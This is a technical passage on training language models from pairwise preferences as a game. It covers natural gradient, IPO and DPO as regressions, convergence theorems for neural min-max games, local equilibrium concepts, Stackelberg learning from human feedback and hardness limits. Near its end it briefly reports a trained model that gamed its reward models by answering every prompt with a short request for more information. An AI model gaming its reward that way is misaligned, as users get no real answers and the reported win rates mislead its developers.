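Natural gradient can be much faster than plain gradient ascent. In the two-response game, it reaches an exploitability of 0.001 in 27 steps instead of 1,050. Suppose the reference policy gives the better response only once in about 22,000 answers (odds of e^(−10)), training starts from the reference policy, and τ = 0.01. Plain gradient ascent with a step size of 1 then takes about 116,000 steps to raise that response's probability to 50%, while natural gradient takes 69.

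Natural gradient does not prevent cycling, however. Near the equilibrium of the A, B, C game, plain gradient steps on the logits drift outwards by about 10% per circuit of about 218 steps, compared with 37% per circuit of 63 steps for multiplicative weights. Training still needs one of the remedies from the previous section.

The natural gradient also does not add policies that the network cannot represent. In the one-number network, it changes how fast h rises but not the direction, so training still ends with the network always answering A. For a general network, the natural gradient is the change in weights that best fits the brackets by least squares, with each response weighted by its probability. The update leaves out any part of the brackets that the network cannot fit.

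The exact matrix is also impractical for a large model, since 7 billion weights would give it about 5 × 10^19 entries. Munos and colleagues train their network version of Nash-MD with a regularised policy gradient, using the preference model's output for each sampled response as the reward. An ordinary policy gradient includes the factor π(y), so it would not reproduce the tabular update even on a softmax table.

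### Turn each game step into a regression

A more practical route starts from the policy that the tabular rule asks for next and trains the network to match it. Multiplicative weights asks for the log-ratio of any two responses to change by

η [P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t)].

The normalising constant has cancelled, so a developer can sample pairs of responses and fit these changes by least squares, as in supervised learning.

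The win rates do not have to be known. Write f(y) = log(π_θ(y)/π_t(y)) for the change in a response's log-probability. For each sampled pair, ask a judge for one verdict and minimise

(f(winner) − f(loser) − η/2)².

This is the IPO loss with the current policy as its reference. It has the same minimiser as the regression on true win rates, provided both responses are drawn independently from π_t. If a verdict counts as +½ when y wins and −½ when y' wins, then multiplying f(y) − f(y') by the verdict gives the same average as multiplying it by the difference in win rates. The verdicts enter the part of the loss that depends on f only through this product, so the two losses differ by a constant.

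In the A, B, C game, no change in log-probabilities can match all three direct margins, because the differences must sum to zero around the cycle. Starting from the uniform policy with η = 1, the regression gives 0.1, 0 and −0.1, the exact differences in win rate against the uniform policy. If the pairs come from an old dataset, the regression fits win rates against the policy that produced it. Munos and colleagues note that online IPO, which keeps sampling new responses, approximates the Nash equilibrium through self-play.

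DPO replaces the squared error with a logistic loss, so it fits log-odds rather than differences in probability. If a response wins every sampled comparison, its target is infinite under DPO, whereas under IPO the target for each comparison is a change of only η/2. This helps explain why iterative DPO jumped between near-certain policies in *COMAL*'s simulation.

### How accurate each fit must be

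Regression moves the difficulty from the game to the fit, and a network never fits perfectly. D'Orazio, Vucetic and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Hidden Monotone Variational Inequalities with Surrogate Losses*, work out how much error a game can tolerate. They study problems that are monotone in the networks' outputs z, though not in the weights. Let g(θ) be the outputs for weights θ and let F(z) be the players' loss gradients with respect to the outputs, stacked into one vector. Each round computes F once and then trains the weights to reduce the surrogate loss

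ℓ_t(θ) = ½ ‖g(θ) − [g(θ_t) − ηF(g(θ_t))]‖².

Any optimiser works as long as each round leaves at most a fraction α² of the excess loss, meaning the loss above its lowest achievable value.

The theorem requires the set of achievable outputs to be convex, with the solution in its interior. F must be strongly monotone with constant m, so that (F(z₁) − F(z₂)) · (z₁ − z₂) ≥ m‖z₁ − z₂‖². Between any two outputs, F may change by at most L times the distance between them. If α < m/L and η is small enough, the outputs converge to the solution at a linear rate. With α at most m/(2L) and a suitable η, the squared distance to the solution shrinks by at least a fraction m²/(5L²) per round. For m/L = 0.1, this means each fit may leave at most 0.25% of the excess loss, and the squared distance falls by a factor of 100 within about 2,300 rounds.

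Ordinary minimisation is far more forgiving, since any α below 1 is enough there. D'Orazio and colleagues show the contrast with the game in which x minimises and y maximises

½x² + xy − ½y².

The game's field has one part that pulls both players towards zero and another that rotates them around it. A bad fit can keep the rotation but lose the pull. The players then follow the field of the earlier game xz, with y in place of z, and spiral outward. Such a fit removes exactly half the excess loss in every round, so α = 1/√2. Since m = 1 and L = √2, this failure occurs exactly at α = m/L, and the theorem's limit cannot be relaxed for this game.

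The requirement is stricter when each round uses a noisy, unbiased estimate of F. The theorem then requires α² < ηm and guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution. With η = m = 0.1, each fit must remove more than 99% of the excess loss on average. Smaller steps reduce the effect of the noise but require even better fits.

The penalised preference game does not quite satisfy these conditions. The gradient of a KL penalty contains log π(y), which changes arbitrarily fast as π(y) approaches zero, so no finite L exists. Keeping every probability above some floor makes L finite, but m/L is then on the order of the floor, so the fits would have to be almost perfect. The theorem also uses Euclidean distance between outputs, while IPO-style regression compares log-probabilities. The noisy version assumes that outputs can take any real value, which probabilities cannot. Without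 a penalty, the game is not strongly monotone.

The method still did well when D'Orazio and colleagues had two players learn rock-paper-scissors, with each player's strategy computed from five parameters through fixed random matrices and a softmax. Plain gradient descent-ascent was unstable. A method that solves a linear approximation to each regression converged at a linear rate, and taking several ordinary gradient steps per round also helped. Ten steps worked better than a hundred, so the closest fit did not give the fastest convergence. When predicting future rewards for simulated robots, training repeatedly on each batch gave lower errors than the standard one-step method for the same amount of data. Needing less data would also matter when each batch consists of human judgements.

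### Games that are convex-concave behind the weights

Some results cover gradient descent-ascent on the weights themselves, with no regression in between. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2021), in *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent*, define a hidden convex-concave game as

min over θ, max over φ of L(F(θ), G(φ)),

where L is now a payoff that is convex-concave in the outputs F and G. They call the weights that produce an equilibrium of the output game a von Neumann solution. The weights can also get stuck elsewhere, at points where an output stops responding to them.

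Their theorems concern continuous time, the limit of very small steps. If the payoff is strictly convex-concave in the outputs, the outputs converge to equilibrium from any safe starting point. A starting point is safe if each output can reach its equilibrium value by following its gradient, up or down, without meeting a point where the gradient vanishes. If the output game is bilinear, like the preference game without a penalty, the players can circle the equilibrium forever without converging to it. Adding a small penalty restores convergence, though to a slightly shifted solution, and a larger penalty speeds up convergence.

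The two-response game fits this theory. The sigmoid's slope is never zero, so with a KL penalty every starting weight is safe and θ converges to 0.2/τ. Without a penalty, no starting weight is safe.

The theorems do not extend to three responses under a softmax because Flokas and colleagues assume that each output has its own weights. In a softmax, raising one logit lowers the probability of every other response. Layers shared between outputs also violate the assumption.

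When outputs share weights, proofs use the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Its smallest singular value measures how strongly small changes in the weights can move the outputs in the least responsive direction. If it is zero, no small change in the weights moves the outputs in that direction, and training can stall.

This value cannot stay above a fixed positive bound when the outputs come from a softmax. With two responses, if the slope of σ(θ) were at least some c > 0 everywhere, the probability would exceed 1 after θ had increased by 1/c. D'Orazio and colleagues prove more generally that a smooth network must have unbounded outputs if its Jacobian's singular values stay between fixed positive bounds. An earlier convergence proof by Sakos and colleagues assumes both such a Jacobian and bounded outputs, which are incompatible.

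### A convergence theorem for two-layer networks

The way around this is to require a well-conditioned Jacobian only near the starting weights and to show that training never leaves that region. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, do this for two networks of the form W₂ψ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are trainable matrices and ψ is an activation function applied to each hidden unit. Stack each network's outputs on its n training examples into vectors F and G. The payoff is

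I(F) + FᵀAG − J(G),

and the first network minimises it while the second maximises it.

The theorem makes the following assumptions.

- **Payoff.** I and J are smooth and strongly convex in the outputs, and their gradients grow at most linearly with the outputs. The matrix A is fixed, known and bounded.
- **Activation.** ψ is twice differentiable with bounded derivatives, ψ(0) = 0, and ψ is not an odd function. Shrinking the input by some factor must also change the output by an amount between two fixed powers of that factor.
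- **Data.** The inputs are vectors of length d with norm 1, there are at least d of them, and they spread fairly evenly over the input space.
- **Start.** All weights are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero. In each network, the standard deviations of the two layers have a product of at most order 1/√(d × width).
- **Width.** Each network has at least about m²n³/d hidden units, up to constants and logarithms, where m is the strong convexity constant.
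- **Existence.** The game over the weights has a saddle point, and each player has a best reply to any weights of the other.

Under these conditions, alternating gradient descent-ascent with fixed step sizes converges to a saddle point with high probability. The number of steps needed to reduce the duality gap to ε grows like (L/m)³ log(1/ε), where L bounds how fast the payoff's gradients change.

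The proof first replaces convexity with a weaker property. By the chain rule, a player's gradient with respect to its weights is at least s times as long as its gradient with respect to its outputs, where s is the smallest singular value of the Jacobian. Strong convexity in the outputs then gives

½ ‖gradient‖² ≥ m s² × (distance of the payoff from its best value against the current opponent).

This is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. Where it holds for both players, a point with zero gradients is a saddle point, and an earlier theorem by Yang, Kiyavash and He shows that alternating updates converge at a linear rate.

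The remaining step is to keep s away from zero. A wide network with random weights starts with a large s. The Jacobian changes gradually, so s stays at least half its starting value within a ball around the starting weights. Because the updates shrink geometrically, the path of the weights has a finite length, proportional to the square root of a quantity that measures how far the players start from equilibrium. As width increases, the ball's radius grows faster than the path's length, and at the required width the path fits inside.

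The proof depends on the order of updates, since simultaneous updates can diverge even when both players satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. It also depends on the step sizes, which are c²/(18L³) for the first player and 1/L for the second, where c is the second player's constant in that condition and L is the smoothness constant in the weights. With L = 1 and c = 0.1, the first player's step size is 1,800 times smaller than the second's.

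The last step of the proof gives a width of n⁴/d³, which matches the stated n³/d only when n is about d². With n = d³ examples, the required width is d times larger than stated, and without the assumption of evenly spread data it rises to n⁴. The factor m² is also misleading, because it implies that a narrower network is enough when the penalty is weaker. The terms that couple the players require n³/d regardless of m, and the bound treats some factors as constants although they grow as m shrinks.

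For 10,000 examples of dimension 100, where n = d², even the smallest of these widths is about 10 billion hidden units, with a trillion weights in the first layer, ignoring constants. For ordinary loss minimisation, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis cite a result that needs a width of about n^(3/2), or a million for the same data.

They suggest that the theorem extends to GELU, a common smooth activation, but GELU violates the scaling condition as written. Its value is almost zero at −10 but −0.16 at −1, so shrinking the input can make the output vastly larger in magnitude. A softplus function shifted to pass through the origin does satisfy the conditions.

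No experiment tests this theorem. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis do test a companion result, in which the players optimise the inputs to fixed random networks. In rock-paper-scissors, both players reached the equilibrium within 100,000 steps. However, the penalty was the squared distance from the equilibrium, an even mixture of the three moves, so it pulled the players directly towards it. A developer who does not know the equilibrium in advance cannot choose such a penalty.

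### The assumptions applied to a transformer

The table compares the two-layer theorem with a typical preference-learning run, in which a transformer with a softmax output learns from verdicts on sampled responses.

| Assumption | In a typical run | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum payoff | Win rate minus ½, with each KL penalty counted as the other player's gain | Yes |
| Strongly convex-concave in the outputs, with a bilinear coupling | True of the probabilities of complete responses if there is a KL penalty, but false of logits and next-token probabilities | Only for complete responses |
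| Well-conditioned Jacobian near the start | There are far more possible responses than weights | No, for complete responses |
| Known coupling matrix and full gradients | A judge gives noisy verdicts on a few sampled pairs | No |
| Two fully connected layers | Many layers, with attention | No |
| Width of order n³/d | A few thousand units per layer | No |
| Gaussian starting weights | Weights from earlier training | No |
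| Two networks that update in turn | Usually one network playing against itself | No, but a developer could arrange it |
| A saddle point over the weights | Exists if the network can produce the regularised equilibrium | Unknown |

No choice of outputs satisfies the conditions in both the second and third rows. If the outputs are the probabilities of complete responses, the game is convex-concave, as required. But a well-conditioned Jacobian needs at least as many weights as outputs, and 7 billion weights cannot control 10^5000 probabilities independently.

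The count is smaller if the outputs are the next-token logits on the training data. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 7 billion weights could in principle control the logits at 70,000 positions, or 70 responses of 1,000 tokens each. But the payoff is no longer convex-concave in these logits, because of the softmax and because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, as in the example of conversations in English and French.

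The starting weights are a smaller obstacle than the table suggests. The proof uses random weights mainly to show that the Jacobian is well conditioned and that the players start close enough to equilibrium. Weights from earlier training might satisfy both conditions, but someone would have to check this for the specific network. The noisy verdicts are a harder problem, because the proof does not allow for gradient errors that could move the weights out of the ball. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis list stochastic feedback and transformers among their open problems.

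These failures remove the guarantee, but they don't show that training will fail. With the regression approach, a developer can measure the error. After each round, the developer can sample fresh pairs of responses from the old policy and compare the change in their log-ratio with the change that the tabular rule prescribed. If the network could match the target exactly, α² is the share of the target's variance that the fit leaves unexplained. A single verdict per pair is too noisy for this check, so the target should come from win rates averaged over many opponent responses. In the game ½x² + xy − ½y², training can diverge with a fit that explains half the variance, even though such a fit would be adequate progress in many supervised tasks.

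## Choose a weaker solution when the game is not convex-concave

A game over network weights may have no Nash equilibrium, so papers often use a weaker solution. It may require that neither player can gain by a small change, that one player has chosen well given that the other will reply, or only that both gradients are zero. In a convex-concave game with an equilibrium, each of these conditions gives the first player an equilibrium strategy. In other games the conditions differ, and a policy that satisfies one of them can still lose badly to a new opponent.

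### Definitions

Let x and y be the strategies of two players, where x minimises and y maximises a payoff f(x, y). A pair (x\*, y\*) is a local Nash equilibrium if, for some δ > 0,

f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ f(x, y\*) for all x within δ of x\* and all y within δ of y\*.

The second derivatives f_xx, f_xy and f_yy are matrices when a strategy is a list of weights. Away from the edges of the strategy sets, a point with zero gradients is a local Nash equilibrium if f_xx is positive definite and f_yy is negative definite. It is not a local Nash equilibrium if f_xx has a negative eigenvalue or f_yy has a positive eigenvalue.

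In a Stackelberg equilibrium, x commits first and y replies. The first player minimises φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y), and y\* is a best reply to x\*. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argue that this order of moves suits adversarial training and GANs better than simultaneous play, and they define a local version of it. A pair is a local minimax point if there is a function h, with h(δ) → 0 as δ → 0, such that for every small enough δ

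f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ max over y' within h(δ) of y\* of f(x, y'),

again for x and y within δ of x\* and y\*. The second player may adjust its reply when x changes, but only slightly. For a point with zero gradients, it is sufficient that f_yy is negative definite and

f_xx − f_xy f_yy⁻¹ f_yx

is positive definite. This expression is the curvature of the payoff in x after y has adjusted.

A first-order stationary point asks for less. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, define an ε-approximate version for strategy sets X and Y by

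−∇ₓf(x, y) · (x' − x) ≤ ε and ∇_y f(x, y) · (y' − y) ≤ ε for all x' in X and y' in Y.

At ε = 0 neither player has an improving direction, and away from the edges of the sets both gradients are zero.

### A quadratic example

The function f(x, y) = −x² + 4xy − y² has a stationary point at the origin, where its partial derivatives, −2x + 4y and 4x − 2y, are both zero. Its second derivatives are f_xx = −2, f_xy = 4 and f_yy = −2.

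The origin is not a local Nash equilibrium because f_xx is negative. If y stays at 0, the payoff is −x², and the minimising player gains by moving in either direction.

It is a local minimax point, however, because f_yy is negative and

f_xx − f_xy f_yy⁻¹ f_yx = −2 − 4 × (−½) × 4 = 6.

The second player's best reply to x is y = 2x, which makes the payoff 3x². Moving away from zero therefore leaves the first player worse off once the second player has replied.

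If both strategies must lie between −1 and 1, the origin is also a Stackelberg equilibrium, with a payoff of 0. But if y commits first, its best choice is 0, and x then moves to 1 or −1 for a payoff of −1. The max-min is −1 and the min-max is 0, so the game has no Nash equilibrium without randomisation.

### Which solutions exist, and what they guarantee

Every Nash equilibrium is a local Nash equilibrium, every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point, and every local minimax point is stationary. Only stationary points are certain to exist under the usual conditions, which are compact convex strategy sets and a continuous gradient. The reason is that stationary points are the fixed points of gradient descent-ascent with a projection back onto the sets, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees such a fixed point. (Finding one is another matter, which the next section covers.)

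Jin and colleagues give f(x, y) = sin(x + y) as an example of a game with no local Nash equilibrium. Wherever its gradient is zero, f_xx and f_yy are both 1 or both −1, so one player is always at its worst nearby choice. Points with x + y = π/2 are still local minimax points, since y can cancel any small change in x.

Local minimax points can be missing too. Let f(x, y) = y² − 2xy, with both strategies between −1 and 1. The payoff is convex in y, so the maximising player's best reply is 1 or −1. While y stays at 1, the minimising player keeps increasing x, but when x reaches 1, y = 1 has become the worst reply. The same happens at (−1, −1) with the signs reversed. The point (1, 1) is still stationary, although the maximising player gets −1 there and would get 3 by switching to y = −1.

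A Stackelberg equilibrium exists whenever the payoff is continuous and the strategy sets are compact, but it need not be stationary. Jin and colleagues give the example 0.2xy − cos y, which can be checked for y between −2π and 2π. At x = 0 the second player has two best replies, π and −π. If x becomes positive, π gives the second player a higher payoff, and if x becomes negative, −π does, so x = 0 is the first player's best commitment. But at (0, π) the gradient in x is 0.2π, so a gradient step moves x away from 0. Tied attacks cause the same problem in adversarial training. The problem cannot arise if the payoff is strongly concave in y, and the Stackelberg equilibrium is then also a local minimax point.

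Suppose h is restricted to between −5 and 5 in the earlier network, which gives A, B and C logits h, 0 and −h. Both players choosing h = 5 is a local Nash equilibrium, because lowering h slightly loses more comparisons than it wins. That policy answers A 99% of the time. The same network with h = −5 answers C 99% of the time and beats the h = 5 policy in 59.5% of comparisons. The local equilibrium's win-rate guarantee holds only against opponents with nearby weights, and people deploying a model can't restrict its opponents to those.

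A Stackelberg equilibrium does give a guarantee against every opponent considered, though possibly a low one. If the first player must use this network and the second may use any policy, the first player's best commitment is the least exploitable policy found earlier (19% A, 31% B and 50% C), which wins at least 45.7% of comparisons against any opponent.

| Solution | Must it exist on compact sets? | Is it stationary? | Guarantee for a policy in the preference game |
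|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium over weights | No | Yes | Wins at least half against any policy the network can produce |
| Local Nash equilibrium | No | Yes | Wins at least half against policies with nearby weights |
| Stackelberg equilibrium | Yes | Not always | The policy that commits wins at least the max-min against any allowed opponent, which may be below half |
| Local minimax point | No | Yes | The policy that commits does no worse than now against nearby replies |
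| First-order stationary point | Yes | Yes | None |

Farnia and Ozdaglar's proximal equilibrium lies between the Nash and Stackelberg definitions, since it lets the second player respond but charges it for moving.

The difference between local Nash and local minimax matters less in self-play. Swapping the players in the preference game reverses the sign of the payoff (after subtracting ½), so f_xx = −f_yy when both players use the same weights. If f_yy is negative definite, f_xx is therefore positive definite, and the point is a local Nash equilibrium. The weaker definition, local minimax, is therefore useful mainly when the players differ, as with an attacker and a defender.

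### Where gradient descent-ascent can settle

Let the step size for y be γ times the step size for x. In the quadratic example, with very small steps, the players follow

dx/dt = (2x − 4y)/γ and dy/dt = 4x − 2y.

The matrix of this system has trace 2/γ − 2 and determinant 12/γ. The players approach the origin only if the trace is negative, which requires γ > 1. With equal steps of 0.1, they spiral outwards by about 6% per step. Halving x's step makes them spiral inwards by about 2% per step. The origin is the best commitment for x in both cases, but gradient descent-ascent finds it only when the replying player learns faster.

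No fixed ratio γ is enough for every game. For f(x, y) = −kx² + bxy − y² with b² > 4k, the origin is a local minimax point, but it attracts gradient descent-ascent only if γ > k. Jin and colleagues prove that as γ goes to infinity, the points where gradient descent-ascent can settle become exactly the local minimax points, except in degenerate cases where f_yy is singular. Strict local Nash equilibria attract gradient descent-ascent at every ratio if the steps are small enough.

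At a fixed ratio, the players can also settle where neither is playing well. Give each player two numbers and let

f = (−x₁² + 4x₁y₁ − 2y₁²) + (2x₂² + 4x₂y₂ + y₂²).

At the origin, the minimising player could gain by changing x₁, and the maximising player could gain by changing y₂. Yet both players converge to the origin when they take equal small steps, because a coupling term in each bracket returns them to it before either can benefit. A step-size ratio above 2 makes the origin unstable.

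Training may also fail to approach any stationary point. *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) studies a family of methods that includes gradient descent-ascent, extragradient, optimistic updates and versions that update the players in turn. When the steps shrink at a suitable rate and the gradient noise has bounded variance, all of these methods end up following the same continuous flow. Any set that attracts the flow then also attracts the methods with high probability, if they start close enough to it and take small enough steps.

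Their first example is f(x, y) = xy + c(½y² − ¼y⁴), with c small. Under the flow, r²/2 changes at the rate c(y² − y⁴), where r is the distance from the origin. Over one circuit, y² averages r²/2 and y⁴ averages 3r⁴/8, so the average rate is zero at r² = 4/3. The players drift towards this circle from both inside and outside. The only stationary point is the origin, so players on the circle never reach one.

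Extragradient converges when c = 0, but with shrinking steps any positive c, however small, also prevents it from reaching the origin. It reaches the origin with a fixed step larger than about c, but this is a poor outcome because y = 0 is the maximising player's worst nearby reply to x = 0.

In Hsieh and colleagues' second example, an unstable cycle surrounds a stable stationary point near (0.08, 0.41), so noisy training that starts outside the cycle is unlikely to get inside. The payoff is f(x, y) = x(y − 0.45) + q(x) − q(y), with q(z) = ¼z² − ½z⁴ + z⁶/6. They call the point a desirable solution, but f_yy is about 0.37 there, so the maximising player could gain by a small move. The point is a local solution only for the game in which y commits first. The quadratic with equal steps is a clearer example of training that avoids a good point.

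Neither Adam, the usual optimiser for neural networks, nor the tested methods that use second derivatives solved either example. The paper leaves open whether such cycles occur in large-scale training.

If one player's best reply is easy to compute, it is safer to find a nearly optimal y before every gradient step on x. Jin and colleagues show that this approaches points where φ is nearly stationary, up to an error that depends on how good the replies are. In the first of Hsieh and colleagues' examples, the best reply to a positive x is positive and pushes x down, while the best reply to a negative x pushes it up. The first player therefore ends within about one step of x = 0, its Stackelberg strategy, instead of circling. For an attacker and a defender, this means training the attacker nearly to completion after each change to the defender.

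### When a zero gradient means nothing

In probability space, an ε-stationary pair has a duality gap of at most 2ε. The payoff is concave in the maximising player's policy, so changing that policy cannot gain more than the linear estimate from the gradient, and the same holds for the other player. In the preference game without a penalty, the smallest ε for which a policy paired with itself is ε-stationary equals the policy's exploitability.

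In weight space this can fail completely. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights is

∇_θ f = Jᵀ ∇_π f,

where J is the Jacobian of the response probabilities. The left-hand side can be zero because the policy is good, or because J maps a large improvement in the probabilities to nothing.

In the earlier one-weight network example, the better response wins 70% of the time. At θ = −10, the network gives the better response in only about one of 22,000 answers. The payoff's slope there is 0.2σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)), or about 0.000009. If θ is limited to the range from −20 to 20, it can improve by at most 30, so ε is about 30 × 0.000009, or 0.0003. A researcher could report this as convergence, although an opponent that always gives the better response wins almost 70% of comparisons. The same policy has ε = 0.2 in probability space.

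The same thing happens with any number of responses and any preference function. If a softmax policy gives one response probability 1 − δ, the absolute values of the entries of its gradient with respect to the logits add up to at most 2δ. A model that nearly always produces gibberish therefore passes the test as easily as one that nearly always produces the best answer.

The gradient can also vanish without saturation. Suppose the network gives the better response with probability σ(w₁w₂) and both weights are zero. Changing either weight alone leaves this probability unchanged, so the gradient is exactly zero, even though the policy gives each response half the time and has exploitability 0.1. The second derivatives reveal the problem here, because increasing both weights together makes the better response more likely. With a product of three weights, the second derivatives are zero too.

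A developer who reports a gradient norm should therefore also report how strongly the weights control the probabilities. In the one-weight network, dividing the slope of 0.000009 by the Jacobian, σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)), recovers 0.2. Nobody can compute the full Jacobian for a language model, so training a new opponent against the frozen policy is a more practical test.

### Let a second policy see the answer

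Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, choose a sequential game on purpose, not because the simultaneous one is too hard to solve. A leader writes a response y, and a follower sees both the prompt and y before writing its own response y'. With the prompt omitted, the objective is

max over π, min over ω of E[P(y ≻ y') + τ_F KL(ω(· | y)‖ω_ref(· | y))] − τ_L KL(π‖μ),

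where y comes from the leader's policy π and y' from the follower's policy ω(· | y).

The important change is that the follower sees the leader's response. If the follower saw only the leader's policy, the leader's best commitment in probability space would still be an ordinary equilibrium policy, because max-min and min-max are equal there.

The existence proof needs no minimax theorem. For each response y, the follower faces an ordinary reward problem with a KL penalty, whose only solution is

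ω\*(y' | y) ∝ ω_ref(y' | y) exp(P(y' ≻ y)/τ_F).

This does not depend on the leader's policy. Substituting it into the objective leaves the leader with a fixed reward for each response,

r(y) = −τ_F log Σ_y' ω_ref(y' | y) exp(−P(y ≻ y')/τ_F),

so the leader's only solution is π\*(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(r(y)/τ_L). Unlike the regularised equilibrium, this formula does not have π on both sides. Preferences may be cyclic, but the leader still ends up maximising a single score, which measures how well a response stands up to a reply. (The published proof omits the follower's KL term from this score. That does not affect uniqueness, but in the A, B, C game with both penalties at 0.1 and uniform references it raises the leader's share of A from 62% to 67%.)

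Without penalties, the leader can always commit to one response. In the A, B, C game, the leader commits to A, the max-min choice found earlier, and the follower answers with C.

The leader now wins only 40% of the time. An equilibrium policy of the simultaneous game would guarantee at least a 50% win rate against an opponent that cannot see its answers, but would win only 31.7% of the time against a follower that can, so which policy is safer depends on what the opponent will know. In a population split among three cyclic rankings, the leader follows the largest group, so a small change in group sizes can change its answer completely, while the simultaneous equilibrium changes smoothly. A positive τ_L makes the leader's answer change more gradually.

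Pásztor and colleagues see the follower as a way to serve individual users. Suppose the three groups are equally large and a user keeps asking until their favourite response appears. Independent draws from the equilibrium policy produce it within two attempts 56% of the time and within three attempts 70% of the time. With the leader and follower, the figures are 67% and 100%, because the follower moves around the cycle. In this small example, the equilibrium policy would do equally well if it never repeated an answer.

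### Training the leader and follower

The algorithm, StackelbergGDA, updates both policies by gradient descent-ascent, with a larger step for the follower. The payoff is concave in π and convex in ω in probability space, so the average of the policies over training converges. Pásztor and colleagues do not guarantee that the last policy converges, and they note that the payoff may not be concave-convex in the network weights.

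For language models, one network plays both roles. As follower, it receives the prompt, the leader's response and an instruction to improve on it. This saves memory, but neither player can then change alone. (Anyone implementing the method should check the printed loss. It gives the follower's penalty the wrong sign, and it uses a ratio of probabilities where the gradient of a KL penalty needs the logarithm of that ratio.)

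The main experiments used HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings of responses on five attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity. Pásztor and colleagues trained one reward model per attribute and compared pairs of responses by the five models' votes. With 20 responses per prompt, these votes formed a cycle on 57% of the validation prompts. This is more direct evidence of cycles within a prompt than the Chatbot Arena rankings, but the reward models matched the human ratings only 59% to 78% of the time, so their errors may have caused some of the cycles.

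The table compares the method with Nash-MD for three sizes of Qwen2.5. The figures are win rates in per cent, according to the same preference model used in training.

| Model size (parameters) | Leader against Nash-MD | Follower against Nash-MD | Follower against leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 50.3 | 59.4 | 60.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 37.7 | 51.1 | 68.7 |
| 3 billion | 36.2 | 49.3 | 68.8 |

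The follower's lead over Nash-MD shrinks to about one percentage point at 1.5 billion parameters and disappears at 3 billion, even though the follower is given a first response before it writes a second. The leader falls well behind. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that a different balance between the two roles or longer training might improve the leader.

The clearest gain is in revising. The smallest follower improved Nash-MD's responses 60.0% of the time, while Nash-MD, given the same instruction, improved its own responses only 49.3% of the time. So the ability to revise seems to come from the training and not just from the prompt.

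High win rates did not always mean good answers. One version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model beat the original about 85% of the time by answering every prompt with a short request for more information. These replies scored well on the reward models for verbosity and complexity.

A larger test used an 8-billion-parameter model and AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by GPT-4 and corrected for length. The win rate rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the leader and 44.6% for the follower, while a DPO model trained from the same starting point scored 33.4%. On a test of following exact instructions, the follower scored 61.9%, below the leader's 71.7% and the original model's 67.5%. None of these experiments trained a new opponent against the leader, so they don't show how close the leader came to the Stackelberg equilibrium.

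### Replace the opponent with a chain of revisions

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that Nash learning is too pessimistic because it prepares for a worst-case opponent. They drop the opponent and repeatedly revise a response instead. If y is the current response, the next is y' with probability

K(y' | y) ∝ μ(y') exp(U(y, y')),

where U is larger when people are more likely to prefer y' to y. With U = P(y' ≻ y)/τ, this is the formula for the Stackelberg follower, with μ as its reference. The target is the stationary distribution of this Markov chain, which one more revision leaves unchanged.

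The chain always converges to it at a linear rate, without small steps or averaging. Let s be the largest error in the best approximation of U(y, y') by a sum g(y) + f(y'). When U is exactly such a sum, the problem reduces to an ordinary reward f, so s measures how far the preferences are from a single score. Each revision multiplies the distance to the target by at most the smaller of s and 1 − e^(−2s). In the A, B, C game, s = 0.2/τ, so this bound is 0.2 at τ = 1 and 0.98 at τ = 0.1.

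Koriyama and Liang also prove that when s is small, the chain and the regularised Nash equilibrium agree to first order. At τ = 1 with a uniform reference, the chain gives A, B and C probabilities of 35.5%, 32.0% and 32.5%, within about 0.1 percentage points of the regularised equilibrium, so most of the benefit should come from the first two revisions.

At τ = 0.1, the chain gives 39%, 29% and 32%, with an exploitability of 0.055, compared with 0.022 for the regularised equilibrium. Reducing τ further raises the chain's exploitability towards 0.067, because the chain then moves from A to C to B and back to A almost every time, and so spends a third of its time on each response whatever the margins are. The case for the chain is theoretical so far, and the chain does not guarantee winning half the time against a new opponent.

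## Know what can be computed in the worst case

A smooth game on compact convex strategy sets always has a first-order stationary point, but no gradient method can find one efficiently in every such game. Researchers proved this limit in 2026, six years after a similar result for games with unusual constraints. The proofs concern the worst case, so a particular training run may still succeed. But they rule out some convergence claims and show what extra assumptions a correct claim needs.

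### Three levels of difficulty

Researchers measure the work a method requires in two ways. In the black-box model, the method can only query the payoff and its gradient at chosen points, and the work is the number of queries. In the white-box model, the method also receives the program that computes the payoff, and the work is the running time. A method counts as efficient if this work is at most polynomial in the number of variables d and in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. Work polynomial in log(1/ε) is better still, because it grows only polynomially with the number of digits of accuracy.

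Convex-concave games are the easiest to solve. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi et al.) cites methods that find an approximate global solution using a number of queries polynomial in d and log(1/ε).

If the payoff is concave in y but not convex in x, the problem includes ordinary minimisation of a non-convex function, since the payoff need not depend on y. No method can efficiently find the global minimum of every such function. Gradient descent finds an ε-stationary point within about 1/ε² queries, and every method needs a number of queries at least polynomial in 1/ε. Similarly, for min-max problems that are concave in y, known methods find local solutions with a number of queries polynomial in d and 1/ε. Training a network for the worst-off group of annotators is one such problem, because the opponent chooses weights on a fixed list of groups and the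 payoff is linear in those weights, however it depends on the network.

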